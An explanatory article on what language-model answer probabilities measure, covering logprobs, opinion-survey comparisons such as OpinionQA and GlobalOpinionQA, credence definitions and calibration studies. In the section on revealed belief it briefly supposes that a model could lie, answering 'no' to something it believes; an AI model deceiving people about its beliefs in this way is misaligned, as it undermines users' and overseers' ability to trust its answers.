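# Language-model answer distributions: the model's own credences or predictions of human opinion

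## What an answer distribution is and the two questions it might answer

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Given a question with a fixed set of answers, a model assigns a probability to each answer, and these probabilities form its answer distribution. Researchers use answer distributions to study which opinions a model expresses, how confidently it expresses them, and how closely its answers resemble those of a human population. They disagree about what the probabilities measure. Some treat them as the model's own degrees of belief, some as an estimate of how a group of people would answer, and some hold that they are neither. The disagreement is sharpest on moral questions, where there are no agreed correct answers to check the probabilities against.

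### From text to probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes a language model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. Each probability estimates how likely that token is to come next.

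The network first computes a score for every token, the logit, which can be any real number. A function named softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. If xₖ is the score of token k and T is a setting known as the temperature, the probability of token k is

pₖ = exp(xₖ / T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ / T)

where the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a case with a vocabulary of only four words. After the words "So long and thanks for", the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The probabilities then depend on the temperature:

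| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

A low temperature moves probability towards the top-scoring token and a high one evens out the probabilities across tokens, but their ranking stays the same. To produce text, the software picks one token at random, weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Because the choice is random, the same question can get different answers.

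The scores come from training, which runs in stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, and becomes a base model. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may answer or may continue with three more quiz questions, since web pages do both. Developers then usually train the model further to act as an assistant, which makes it a post-trained model. They use examples of instructions with suitable responses, and pairs of replies in which people have marked one as better. Jurafsky and Martin show a pair in which a user wants to know how to embezzle money. The preferred reply declines, and the other suggests starting with fake expense reports. Both base and post-trained models have answer distributions, though post-training can change the numbers considerably.

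### Reading off an answer

Suppose a model is asked "Is it morally acceptable to eat meat?" and may reply A for "acceptable" or B for "not acceptable". In this example, which uses invented numbers, the model gives the token A a probability of 0.558 and the token B 0.342. The remaining 0.10 lies on tokens that pick neither option, such as the first word of a sentence about how views differ. The usual procedure, called renormalisation, drops this remainder and rescales the other two probabilities to sum to 1. Dividing each by 0.90 gives 0.62 for "acceptable" and 0.38 for "not acceptable".

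*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which compared models with American survey respondents, obtained its distributions this way. Some companies let users retrieve the logarithms of token probabilities, or logprobs. In the example, these are about −0.58 for A and −1.07 for B. Raising e to each logprob recovers the probabilities, and dividing each by their sum gives the answer distribution. At the time, OpenAI's interface returned at most 100 logprobs and AI21 Labs' interface at most 10, so an answer option could be missing from the list. The researchers then bounded its probability, which could not exceed the smallest probability on the list or the total probability left for unlisted tokens.

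An answer's probability is harder to calculate when the model can word the answer freely. A model can affirm something with "Yes", "yes", "sure" or "absolutely", so one method is to add up the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens and divide by the total for affirmative and negative tokens together. The probability of an answer several tokens long is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it.

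Many companies do not disclose token probabilities, so researchers estimate them by asking the question many times, each time in a fresh conversation, and counting the replies. With 100 usable replies from the model in the example, about 62 should be "acceptable", give or take 5; with 1,000 replies, the margin shrinks to about one and a half percentage points. Where logprobs are available, they require far fewer runs. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) used them to get answer distributions for 57,600 prompts, running each prompt once. Sampling 100 replies to each would have taken 5.76 million runs.

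The counts approach the model's probabilities only if the sampling settings leave those probabilities unchanged. At a temperature of 0.5, the 0.62 in the example becomes 0.73, and at a temperature of 2 it becomes 0.56. Another common setting, top-p, restricts sampling to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the token A, at 0.558, is the only one in that set, so the model will reply "acceptable" every time. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1, the value typically used in training, and a top-p threshold of 1, which excludes nothing.

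Entropy, a common summary of an answer distribution, measures how spread out the distribution is. It is the sum of each probability times its logarithm, with the sign reversed. With logarithms to base 2, an even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, the 0.62/0.38 distribution has 0.96, and a 0.95/0.05 distribution has 0.29. Entropy also depends on whether the probabilities are renormalised. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) keeps the leftover probability as an extra outcome, "other", instead of dropping it. Treated this way, the 0.62/0.38 example has three outcomes and an entropy of 1.33 bits.

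### What 0.62 could mean

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the case of someone who has never worked out the 1000th digit of π. That person's credence that the digit is a 7 should be 0.1, even though the digit is fixed rather than random. Credences in moral claims would be of the same sort. If the 0.62 in the example is a credence, the model is 62% confident that eating meat is acceptable.

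An opinion distribution is the set of shares of a named population that choose each answer to a question. If 80% of a country's adults say that eating meat is acceptable and 20% say that it is not, the country's opinion distribution is 0.80/0.20. If we read the model's 0.62 as a population estimate, it is a prediction that 62% of some population would say "acceptable".

Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, found both readings in natural language processing research, often applied to the same numbers, and pointed out that much of the standard wording fits either. They ask whether a model that spreads its probability evenly over all the answers is showing that every answer is plausible to somebody, or that nobody should rely on its prediction. In the meat example, a 0.50/0.50 distribution could come from a model with no information about whether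 eating meat is acceptable, or from one with excellent information about an evenly divided public.

Different facts would show the model's number to be wrong under each reading. If 0.62 is an estimate for the country where 80% say "acceptable", it is 18 points too low. The usual measure of such a gap is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap, and here it is (0.18 + 0.18) / 2 = 0.18. This gap does not count against 0.62 as a credence, because a person can reasonably be 62% confident of something that 80% of the neighbours believe. If eating meat is wrong, a credence of 0.62 that it is acceptable favours the false answer, but an estimate that 62% of a population would call it acceptable could still be exactly right.

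The standard test of credences is calibration across many questions. Of 100 answers that a model gives with a probability of 0.9, about 90 should be correct. A single miss does not show that a credence was unreasonable, just as one wet day does not discredit a forecast of 30% rain. A population estimate, by contrast, can be checked against a survey one question at a time. Testing calibration also requires knowing which answers are correct, and this is what people dispute about moral questions, so the credence reading is much harder to test there. The credence reading would also fail if models have no degrees of belief. Keeling and Street consider it plausible that models have them but find the evidence inconclusive.

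The difference between the two readings is easier to see with a factual question. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) imagine a model that, when asked whether Earth is flat or round, answers "round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10% and "not sure" 10%, proportions based on a 2022 survey of American adults. These figures are about right as an estimate of what American adults say, but a credence of 0.10 in a flat Earth would be absurd.

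The population reading also needs a named population. If 61% of adults in one country and 34% in another accept eating meat, the model's distribution is at a distance of 0.01 from the first and 0.28 from the second, so it is a very good or a very poor estimate depending on which country it was for. Without a named population, the reading is close to unfalsifiable, because some group will probably fit. Lutz and colleagues specified the population in the prompt, with phrases such as "You are a Hispanic woman", and compared the resulting distributions with survey answers from the matching group of Americans. If a question about meat doesn't specify a population, the model's answers could be estimates for American adults, everyone alive, or whoever wrote the model's training text.

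A third possibility is that the numbers are only a rule for producing replies. Wagner and Abend illustrate this with a coin that has a 0.7 chance of landing heads. Suppose someone who knows this has to guess the next toss. Guessing heads every time will be right in 70% of cases, while guessing heads in 70% of cases and tails in the rest will be right in only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A guesser who wants to be right therefore says "heads" with probability 1 while holding a credence of 0.7, so the frequency of the guesses does not match the credence. Wagner and Abend distinguish three distributions: how a text tends to continue, which reply is best, and how likely an event is. Pretraining fits the first and post-training pushes a model towards the second, but people who read off token probabilities often want the third. Wagner and Abend recommend having the model write out its probabilities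 in the reply.

For the meat question, this would mean that the model replies "acceptable" in 62% of conversations because training happened to produce scores that give that rate. This description is true on any view, provided the temperature is 1 and there is no restriction on which answers can be sampled. The dispute is over whether the 0.62 also carries information about what the model believes or what people think.

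### Why a decision can turn on it

Moral philosophers have proposed rules for acting when one is unsure which moral view is correct, and these rules take credences as their input. MacAskill and colleagues defend one that tells a person to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option according to a given moral view. The rule weights each view's figure by the person's credence in that view and adds up the results:

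expected choiceworthiness of an option = Σ (credence in a view × the option's choiceworthiness on that view)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that eating meat scores +1 if it is acceptable and −10 if it is not, while abstaining scores 0 either way. If the model's credence that eating meat is acceptable is 0.62, eating meat scores 0.62 × 1 + 0.38 × (−10) = −3.18. The rule therefore recommends abstaining, although the model thinks eating meat is more likely than not to be acceptable. If the credences are replaced with survey shares from a country where 95% of people call eating meat acceptable, the score becomes 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = +0.45, and the rule recommends eating meat. The recommendation now depends on how many people hold each view, so it can differ between countries even though the animals and the moral arguments are the same. Under a simpler rule, My Favorite Theory, people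 follow whichever moral theory they have most credence in. With survey shares as input, they would in effect follow the most popular theory.

Some researchers deliberately treat the share of people who hold a view as the credence in it. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) consider machines that must act for a morally divided society. If the population is split evenly between two ethical theories, they give each theory a credence of 0.5, though they note that credences may also express one individual's confidence. Using population shares is a defensible way to give each side its share of influence over a public machine. But the weights are then closer to votes than to degrees of belief, and they don't indicate which theory is more likely to be true.

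Some philosophers think moral credences should not guide action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes an externalist position, on which what people ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on their beliefs about ordinary facts, but not on their confidence in any moral principle. An externalist would leave both the 0.62 and the survey share out of the calculation.

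## The distribution as an estimate of how people would answer

A base model's training gives a direct reason to read its answer distribution as a population estimate. The model learns from text that many people wrote, and for each token, training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. Suppose that 80% of the writers who answer the question about eating meat say "acceptable". A model that gives that answer a probability of 0.8 has an average penalty of 0.50, using natural logarithms. At a probability of 0.62 the penalty is 0.58, and at 0.99 it is 0.93. The penalty is lowest when the probability equals the share of writers who give that answer, so a model can arrive at 0.8 by learning how writers' answers are distributed, whether or not it has any view about meat.

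A lot of training text expresses opinions. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), which compares models with exit polls from the 2024 US presidential election, suggests that models may pick up patterns of public sentiment from news articles, opinion pieces and social media posts. Pollsters have a practical interest in this because response rates to American telephone surveys fell from over 35% in the 1990s to 6% in 2018, and training text includes the words of many people who would not answer a pollster's call.

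But the people who write the text are not a representative sample of any country's population. One person may post thousands of comments about meat while a neighbour posts none, so a model that perfectly learns how common each opinion is in the text can still be wrong about how common it is in the population. Later training changes the model's answer distribution again. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) describes pretraining as giving a model a statistical prior over human opinions, which post-training then shifts towards the opinions of the people who rate its replies.

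Polling organisations have published thousands of people's answers to moral and political questions, so researchers can check the population reading directly.

### OpinionQA

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* introduced OpinionQA, a dataset for such tests. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran between 2017 and 2021. The subjects include guns, race, privacy, family life and trust in science. Pew recruits its panel of about 10,000 people by writing to randomly chosen addresses, and it makes arrangements for households without internet access. The polls had between about 2,500 and 10,200 respondents each. The researchers changed the questions as little as they could, rewording some so that each made sense on its own and dropping those whose wording depended on an earlier answer.

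The human side of the comparison is a weighted sum of individual answers:

D(q) = Σₕ wₕ F(h, q)

Here F(h, q) is respondent h's answer to question q, counted as 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and the weights wₕ sum to 1. Pew supplies weights that correct for uneven sampling. For example, if women made up 60% of a poll's respondents but only half the adult population, each woman's answer would count for less than each man's. The researchers calculated one distribution for all respondents and one for each of 60 demographic groups, such as Democrats, widowed people or people aged 65 and over.

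*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, with between 350 million and 178 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The prompt consisted of the question, its lettered options and the word "Answer:". One question was how much the ease of legally obtaining guns contributes to gun violence, with the options "A great deal", "A fair amount", "Not too much", "Not at all" and "Refused". The paper illustrates the method with logprobs of −0.6, −0.8, −13.4 and −14.8 for the first four options, which become 0.55, 0.45 and almost nothing for the last two after renormalisation. The researchers handled "Refused" separately because it has no place on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all". The listed options held at least 30% of the probability on average before renormalisation, so for some models the final distribution may reflect less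 than half of the original probability.

### Scoring the match

Total variation distance ignores the order of the options. If every respondent chose "A great deal", a model that put all its probability on "A fair amount" would be at a distance of 1, and so would a model that put it all on "Not at all". OpinionQA therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far probability must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Each amount moved is multiplied by the number of steps it moves, and the distance is the smallest possible total. The Wasserstein distances for the two models are 1 and 3.

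When the options have a fixed order, a shortcut is to add up each distribution's shares from the top of the scale down, take the gap between the two running totals at each option, and sum the gaps. The table compares the model's answers about guns with an invented set of human answers.

| Option | People | Model | People, running total | Model, running total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
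| A fair amount | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Not too much | 0.20 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Not at all | 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The gaps sum to 0.55. To get a score between 0 and 1, the researchers divided the distance by its largest possible value, which is N − 1 for a question with N options, and subtracted the result from 1. They then averaged over the set of questions Q:

A(D₁, D₂; Q) = (1/|Q|) Σ [1 − W(D₁(q), D₂(q)) / (N − 1)]

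For the question about guns, this gives 1 − 0.55/3, or 0.82. When the last option was a hedge, such as "Neither", the researchers placed it in the middle of the scale.

A distribution with no information in it can score as well as 0.82. If a model spread its probability evenly, with 0.25 on each option, its distance from the people in the table would be 0.50 and its score 0.83, slightly better than the model that put its probability on the two most popular answers in the right order. Scores on this scale are therefore most useful when compared with other scores on the same questions.

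### What OpinionQA found

The researchers called the match between a model's unprompted distribution and the whole public its representativeness. When they shuffled the options as a check, the nine scores ranged from 0.656 to 0.814, with OpenAI's post-trained models at the bottom. With the options in Pew's order, each of the 60 demographic groups was closer to the general public than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans were from each other on climate change.

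The smallest model in the study, ada, had 350 million parameters and the highest score. OpenAI's davinci, with 175 billion, scored 0.804. This would be surprising if the score mainly measured knowledge of American opinion, since davinci was much better at predicting text. A tendency to spread probability evenly would be a simpler explanation, though the scores alone cannot establish it.

Scores varied less between groups than between models. For davinci, the match was 0.801 with people earning under $30,000 a year and 0.777 with those earning $100,000 or more. The post-trained text-davinci-003 matched the higher earners better (0.708, against 0.692 for the lower earners). It was also closer to liberals (0.721) than to people who call themselves very conservative (0.661). All the models matched some groups poorly, including people aged 65 and over, Mormons and widowed people.

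The score also leaves out refusals. Pew's respondents refused to answer 1.5% of the time, while the models assigned the "Refused" option between 1.8% and 21% of the probability on the listed answers.

A second set of tests measured steering, which means adding a description of a group to the prompt. The researchers used 22 groups and 500 questions on which the groups often disagree. They gave the description as an answer to an earlier survey question, as a short biography, or as an instruction to answer as a member of the group would. For each question they kept whichever version came closest to the group's real answers, so the steered scores are an upper limit. Someone without the survey results would not know which version to keep.

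Steering improved the match for every model except ada. The improvement was usually similar across groups, so models that had represented some groups better than others still did so after steering. AI21's j1-grande reached 0.881 for people who had not finished high school and 0.799 for atheists. The gaps were smallest for text-davinci-002, whose steered scores ranged from 0.795 for Muslims to 0.828 for Asian respondents.

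The third measure, consistency, is the share of topics on which a model is closest to the same group as it is overall. Scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.62. Even text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which were closest to liberals in general, were closest to conservatives on religion. This counts somewhat against the idea that each model was estimating the opinions of one fixed group. But the evidence is weak, because the scores for neighbouring groups often differed by only 0.01 or so, and a small change could alter which group was closest. People's opinions do not consistently match one group's across all topics either.

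### GlobalOpinionQA and its three prompts

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to other countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, with 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, which interviews at least 1,200 adults in each participating country. The researchers tested one post-trained model from Anthropic. Most of its pretraining text was in English, and most of the people who gave feedback on its replies were North Americans.

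They measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. To calculate this distance between distributions P and Q, one first takes their average, M = (P + Q)/2, and then measures how far each is from it:

distance = √[½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)]

With base-2 logarithms, the result lies between 0 and 1. For the people and the model in the table about guns, the distance is 0.41 and the similarity is 0.59. The same pair scored 0.82 on OpinionQA's scale, so results from the two datasets are not comparable. The Jensen-Shannon distance also ignores the order of the options. If everyone in one group chose "A great deal" and everyone in another chose "A fair amount", the groups' similarity would be 0, even though those answers are close.

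Durmus and colleagues asked the model the questions in three ways. The default prompt contained only the question and its options. In the cross-national prompt, the researchers first asked the model to say how someone from a particular country would answer, using six countries in all. The third version was the default prompt in Russian, Chinese or Turkish. The model translated the questions itself, and native speakers rated 100 translations per language, giving averages between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5. In the default and cross-national prompts, the researchers also wrote the start of the model's reply, ending in "my answer would be", so that the next token was the letter of an option.

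With the default prompt, the model's answer distributions were most similar to those of the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the prompt named a country such as China or Russia, they were most similar to that country's. Translating the questions did not have this effect. When the questions were in Russian, the model's answers were still closer to those of Americans and Canadians than to those of Russians.

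Durmus and colleagues used the same similarity score for the default and cross-national prompts, but the two prompts are different questions. A reply to "How would someone from Russia answer?" is a claim about Russians, so a survey of Russians can show that it is wrong. The default prompt mentions no population. If its answer distribution differs from Russia's, the distribution may be a poor estimate of Russians' answers, an estimate of other people's answers, or not an estimate of people's answers at all.

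One of the survey questions is whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of both Americans and Russians said it is unacceptable. With the default prompt, the model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% and put 67.3% on "Depends on the situation". After choosing that option, the model wrote that as an AI system it had no personal beliefs on such matters. It would be odd to call this a failed forecast of American opinion, since the prompt contained no request for one.

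With the prompt about Russia, the probability of "Morally unacceptable" rose to 73.9% and that of "Morally acceptable" was 0.5%. The model was wrong about this population, since "acceptable" was the most common answer among Russians in the survey, at 42.1%. It was wrong even if the prompt's wording, "someone" from Russia, is taken to call for a prediction about one person. Such a prediction need not show the full spread of opinion, but it should favor the most common answer. The model's explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity, and Durmus and colleagues suggest that it had learned a superficial association between the country and conservative views.

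The default prompt also produced some very uneven distributions. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians preferred the economy, while the model gave that option a probability of 1.35%. That would be a very bad estimate of opinion in any of the three countries. A simpler explanation is that the model was stating a preference for democracy.

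### What a mismatch means

Both groups of researchers wrote about the opinions that models "reflect" or "represent". In a footnote, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* explains that "LM opinions" is shorthand. Its researchers do not think language models have opinions of their own, and take the answers to reflect the opinions of people involved in designing the models. This rules out the credence reading, but it does not imply that a model estimates American public opinion. A model's answers could clearly reflect the opinions of the people who rated its replies and still be a poor guide to those of the country as a whole.

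In OpinionQA, the model text-davinci-003 expressed more than 99% approval of Joe Biden. This is badly wrong as an estimate of American adults' opinions, but it might instead be an exaggerated version of what the model's raters thought, or the model's own opinion. The similarity score is the same under all three interpretations, because it only measures the distance between two sets of numbers.

Some evidence suggests that raters influence a model's answers. The answers of OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to those of liberal, well-educated and high-earning Americans, which fits the published description of the workers who rated replies for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. Most of those workers were young and had college degrees, and almost none were 65 or over, an age group whose opinions the models matched poorly. The researchers who tested the models did not claim to have recovered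 the raters' views, because OpenAI had not published the data behind those models.

Their policy brief, also titled *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, acknowledges the assumption that a poll of language models can be compared with a poll of people. It adds that the study did not explore whether, or when, people should want models to align with human opinion. In *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, first author Shibani Santurkar said, "The OpinionQA dataset is not a benchmark that should be optimized." The paper had also advised against "indiscriminate" optimisation, because a model that matched human opinion perfectly would also reproduce human biases.

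Earlier in the same article, however, after describing how some models express only the dominant view of certain groups, Santurkar said that models "should be more closely aligned". The two remarks are compatible if a large mismatch is a reason to investigate a model but a perfect match is not the goal. They don't specify what a model's distribution should be. One possible aim is distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as a population does. Durmus and colleagues also set out to measure which views a model over- or under-represents, but declined to say what the ideal level of representation would be.

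### Studies from 2025 and 2026

The models that produced these 2023 results are several generations old. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They used 144 World Values Survey questions and results from 66 countries and regions, and scored the match with OpinionQA's formula. They had each model write out a percentage for every option, rather than using its token probabilities, because earlier work had found that written percentages came closer to human distributions.

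GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1 was closest to the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) and furthest from Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). Its match with China was not especially close, although it performs well in Chinese. In a separate test of six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, larger versions scored higher, with one exception. This would be expected if the score now measured how much a model has learned about people. On OpinionQA, by contrast, the smallest model scored highest.

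The prompt helps explain the difference. Liu and colleagues told the models to base their percentages on "your understanding of how humans may respond". They call this condition "no steering" and the result the model's "opinion distribution", but because of that instruction, the distribution is an estimate of how people would answer. The results cannot show what the same model's distribution means when the prompt contains only the question.

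The instruction also specifies humans in general as the population. A perfect reply would be the world's average distribution, which would not match Egypt's exactly. Liu and colleagues scored the average of the human distributions against each country's distribution and compared the models' scores with that baseline. A model that returned exactly the world average would match the average's score for every country. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the average for the United States, better for some other developed countries, and worse for most of the world. Its estimate for humans in general therefore leans towards rich countries. GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Aya-23, a multilingual model, did not beat the average for any country.

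The models did much better when the prompt named a country. The table gives two models' scores for China and Germany. In the rows marked "with examples", the prompt also contained the country's real answers to five other questions.

| Prompt | GPT-5, China | DeepSeek-R1, China | GPT-5, Germany | DeepSeek-R1, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country, in English | 0.835 | 0.817 | 0.883 | 0.854 |
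| No country, in the local language | 0.860 | 0.850 | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Country named, in English | 0.895 | 0.863 | 0.913 | 0.888 |
| Country named, in the local language | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.913 | 0.905 |
| Country named with examples, in English | 0.900 | 0.888 | 0.898 | 0.858 |
| Country named with examples, in the local language | 0.904 | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.910 |

Switching to the local language improved the match in more than 82% of 240 comparisons, which covered ten countries. Durmus and colleagues had found no such benefit. The two studies used different models, different ways of obtaining the distributions and different translations (the later study took its survey questions from the official questionnaires), so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results. Language is also an imprecise way to specify a population. A dozen of the surveyed countries share Spanish,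 and Liu and colleagues suspect that the models gave something like an average for Spanish speakers.

These gains are good evidence that current models have information about how opinion varies between countries and can use it when asked. They are weaker evidence about what a model's answers represent when the question doesn't name a country. A person with firm views on marriage could also describe how Germans and Chinese people differ on it without changing their own views.

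An estimate can also be out of date. Liu and colleagues compared models with the last three waves of the World Values Survey, using the 75 questions common to all three, and found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were closest to the most recent wave. This is plausible because recent text and recent raters dominate training. But they had selected countries by how well each model matched them in the most recent wave, which may have biased the comparison toward that wave.

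Predicting opinion within one country remains difficult. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) had 18 models predict individual answers and overall opinion on American policy questions, then compared the predictions with the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a survey of American voters and non-voters. The models did better than random guessing, and larger ones were generally more accurate. Their predictions for subgroups were weak, even though simulating subgroups is often given as a reason to use them, and their answers changed substantially when the researchers reworded a prompt without changing its content. Shor and colleagues concluded that the models were not yet reliable enough for practical use. The sensitivity to wording is a particular problem for treating a model's answers as estimates of a population's opinions, because those opinions don't change when the request is reworded.

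## The distribution as the model's own degrees of belief

Supporters of the credence reading can point to a definition that turns token probabilities into a number for any proposition. They can also point out that, on factual questions, these numbers often match how frequently a model is right.

### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, named their definition the Minimal Assent Connection. It starts from the idea that the more confident a model is of a proposition p, the more likely it should be to reply "yes" to the question "Is it the case that p?" A first attempt therefore sets the model's credence in p, written cr(p), equal to the probability of that one token:

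cr(p) = P("yes" | "Is it the case that p?")

Suppose that p is "eating meat is morally acceptable" and that the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30. This is too low to be its credence, because the model can also agree by replying "yeah", "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more". The second step adds up the probabilities of all the replies that express agreement. If AS is the set of these replies, the probability of assent is

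as(p) = Σ P(s | "Is it the case that p?"), summed over every reply s in AS

With another 0.06 on the other forms of agreement, as(p) comes to 0.36. That is still too low, because some of the remaining probability lies on replies that neither affirm nor deny p, such as a statement that an AI model cannot address such issues. In the example, these have a probability of 0.40. The last step leaves them out. It adds up the probabilities of "no", "never" and other forms of disagreement to get the probability of dissent, ds(p), here 0.24, and takes assent as a share of the two:

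cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)) = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.24) = 0.60

Hofweber and colleagues avoid the easier option of telling the model to reply only "yes" or "no", because the instruction changes the text that the model is continuing and they want a method that works for any model. As a shortcut, they accept the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "no" alone has a probability of 0.22 in the example, the shortcut gives 0.58.

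A credence is different from a belief about a probability. A credence of 0.99 that Paris is in France is a very strong belief that Paris is in France, not a belief that there is a 99% chance of it. Similarly, a model should be almost certain that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, so its credence in that claim should be close to 1, although the chance is 0.5.

The definition also leaves out replies in which the model comments on its own certainty, such as "I am quite sure that p" or "it is doubtful". A model should say it is certain only if its credence is high, and researchers may want to test whether a model meets this standard. They could not test this fairly if the credence had been calculated partly from those same expressions of certainty.

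Hofweber and colleagues limit their claim to "revealed" belief, the belief shown in a model's answers. If a model can lie, it can answer "no" to something it believes, and the formula will then return a low number for a strong belief. Correcting for this would require a way to identify a model's beliefs independently of the text it produces, and the researchers do not know whether one exists.

The definition doesn't require a model's credences in p and not-p to sum to 1, since they come from two separate questions. Hofweber and colleagues treat summing to 1 as a norm of rationality that a model can break, and they borrow an argument for it from the philosopher James Joyce. The argument uses a score that adds up each credence's squared distance from the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better. Whether p is true or false, a model with a credence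 of 0.6 in both p and not-p scores 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, while a model with 0.5 in each scores 0.50. The incoherent credences are therefore less accurate in either case, which matters to any believer that aims at the truth.

Models break the norm. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) tested whether the token probabilities for a statement and its negation are consistent, and scores were poor across model families and methods of adjusting the probabilities. On the view of Hofweber and colleagues, this inconsistency makes the models irrational but doesn't show that they lack credences. The same can fairly be said of people, who are often incoherent too. But this view means that no pattern of "yes" probabilities could show that the definition is wrong, so support for the definition has to come from elsewhere.

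### Calibration on factual questions

Credences are more useful if they are calibrated, and calibration is easy to check where the answers are known. Researchers usually summarise it as the expected calibration error. They sort a model's N predictions into bins by confidence, typically ten, and compare the average confidence in each bin Bₘ with the share of its predictions that are correct:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

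If a model makes 100 predictions at 0.9 and gets 80 right, and another 100 at 0.6 and gets 60 right, its calibration error is ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0, or 0.05. A low error does not require much knowledge. On questions with four options, a model that gave each option 0.25 would have an error of zero if all the options counted as predictions, so accuracy matters as well.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of calibration in Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt listed lettered options, the largest models' token probabilities were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. It got much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely.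 The researchers also asked the models whether a proposed answer was true or false and measured the probability of "true", a method close to the yes/no shortcut. The largest model was well calibrated here too, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

These were base models. A version trained further on human ratings looked badly calibrated, though raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three different sets of questions. At that temperature, a 0.95/0.05 distribution becomes 0.76/0.24. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) also found that the model's calibration was worse after post-training. GPT-4 was still much better calibrated than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers to medical exam questions with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time for GPT-4 and 55% for GPT-3.5.

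Later studies have confirmed the difference between base and post-trained models and partly explained it. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 replies, at a temperature of 1, to each of a set of questions without listed options. They grouped the replies by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer, and took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 experiments, base models that answered directly, including some with under a billion parameters, were nearly always well calibrated. Post-trained models were often overconfident.

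They explain the result by the penalty that a base model's training minimises. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on its top answer to certain questions but is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from the top answer on those questions would reduce the penalty, so training should make this change if it is easy to learn. It is easy only if the model can predict from the question how its own answers will be distributed, which is plausible for the capital of France but much less so for a multi-step mathematics problem. Base models did lose their calibration when they reasoned step by step through mathematics problems. On one set of school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up well under 100% of the replies.

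The theory covers training that rewards accurate prediction of text, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after training on ratings or rewards. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the model Mistral 7B. The base version and a second version, trained further on example responses, were reasonably well calibrated, but a third, made by training the second to prefer better replies over worse ones, was not.

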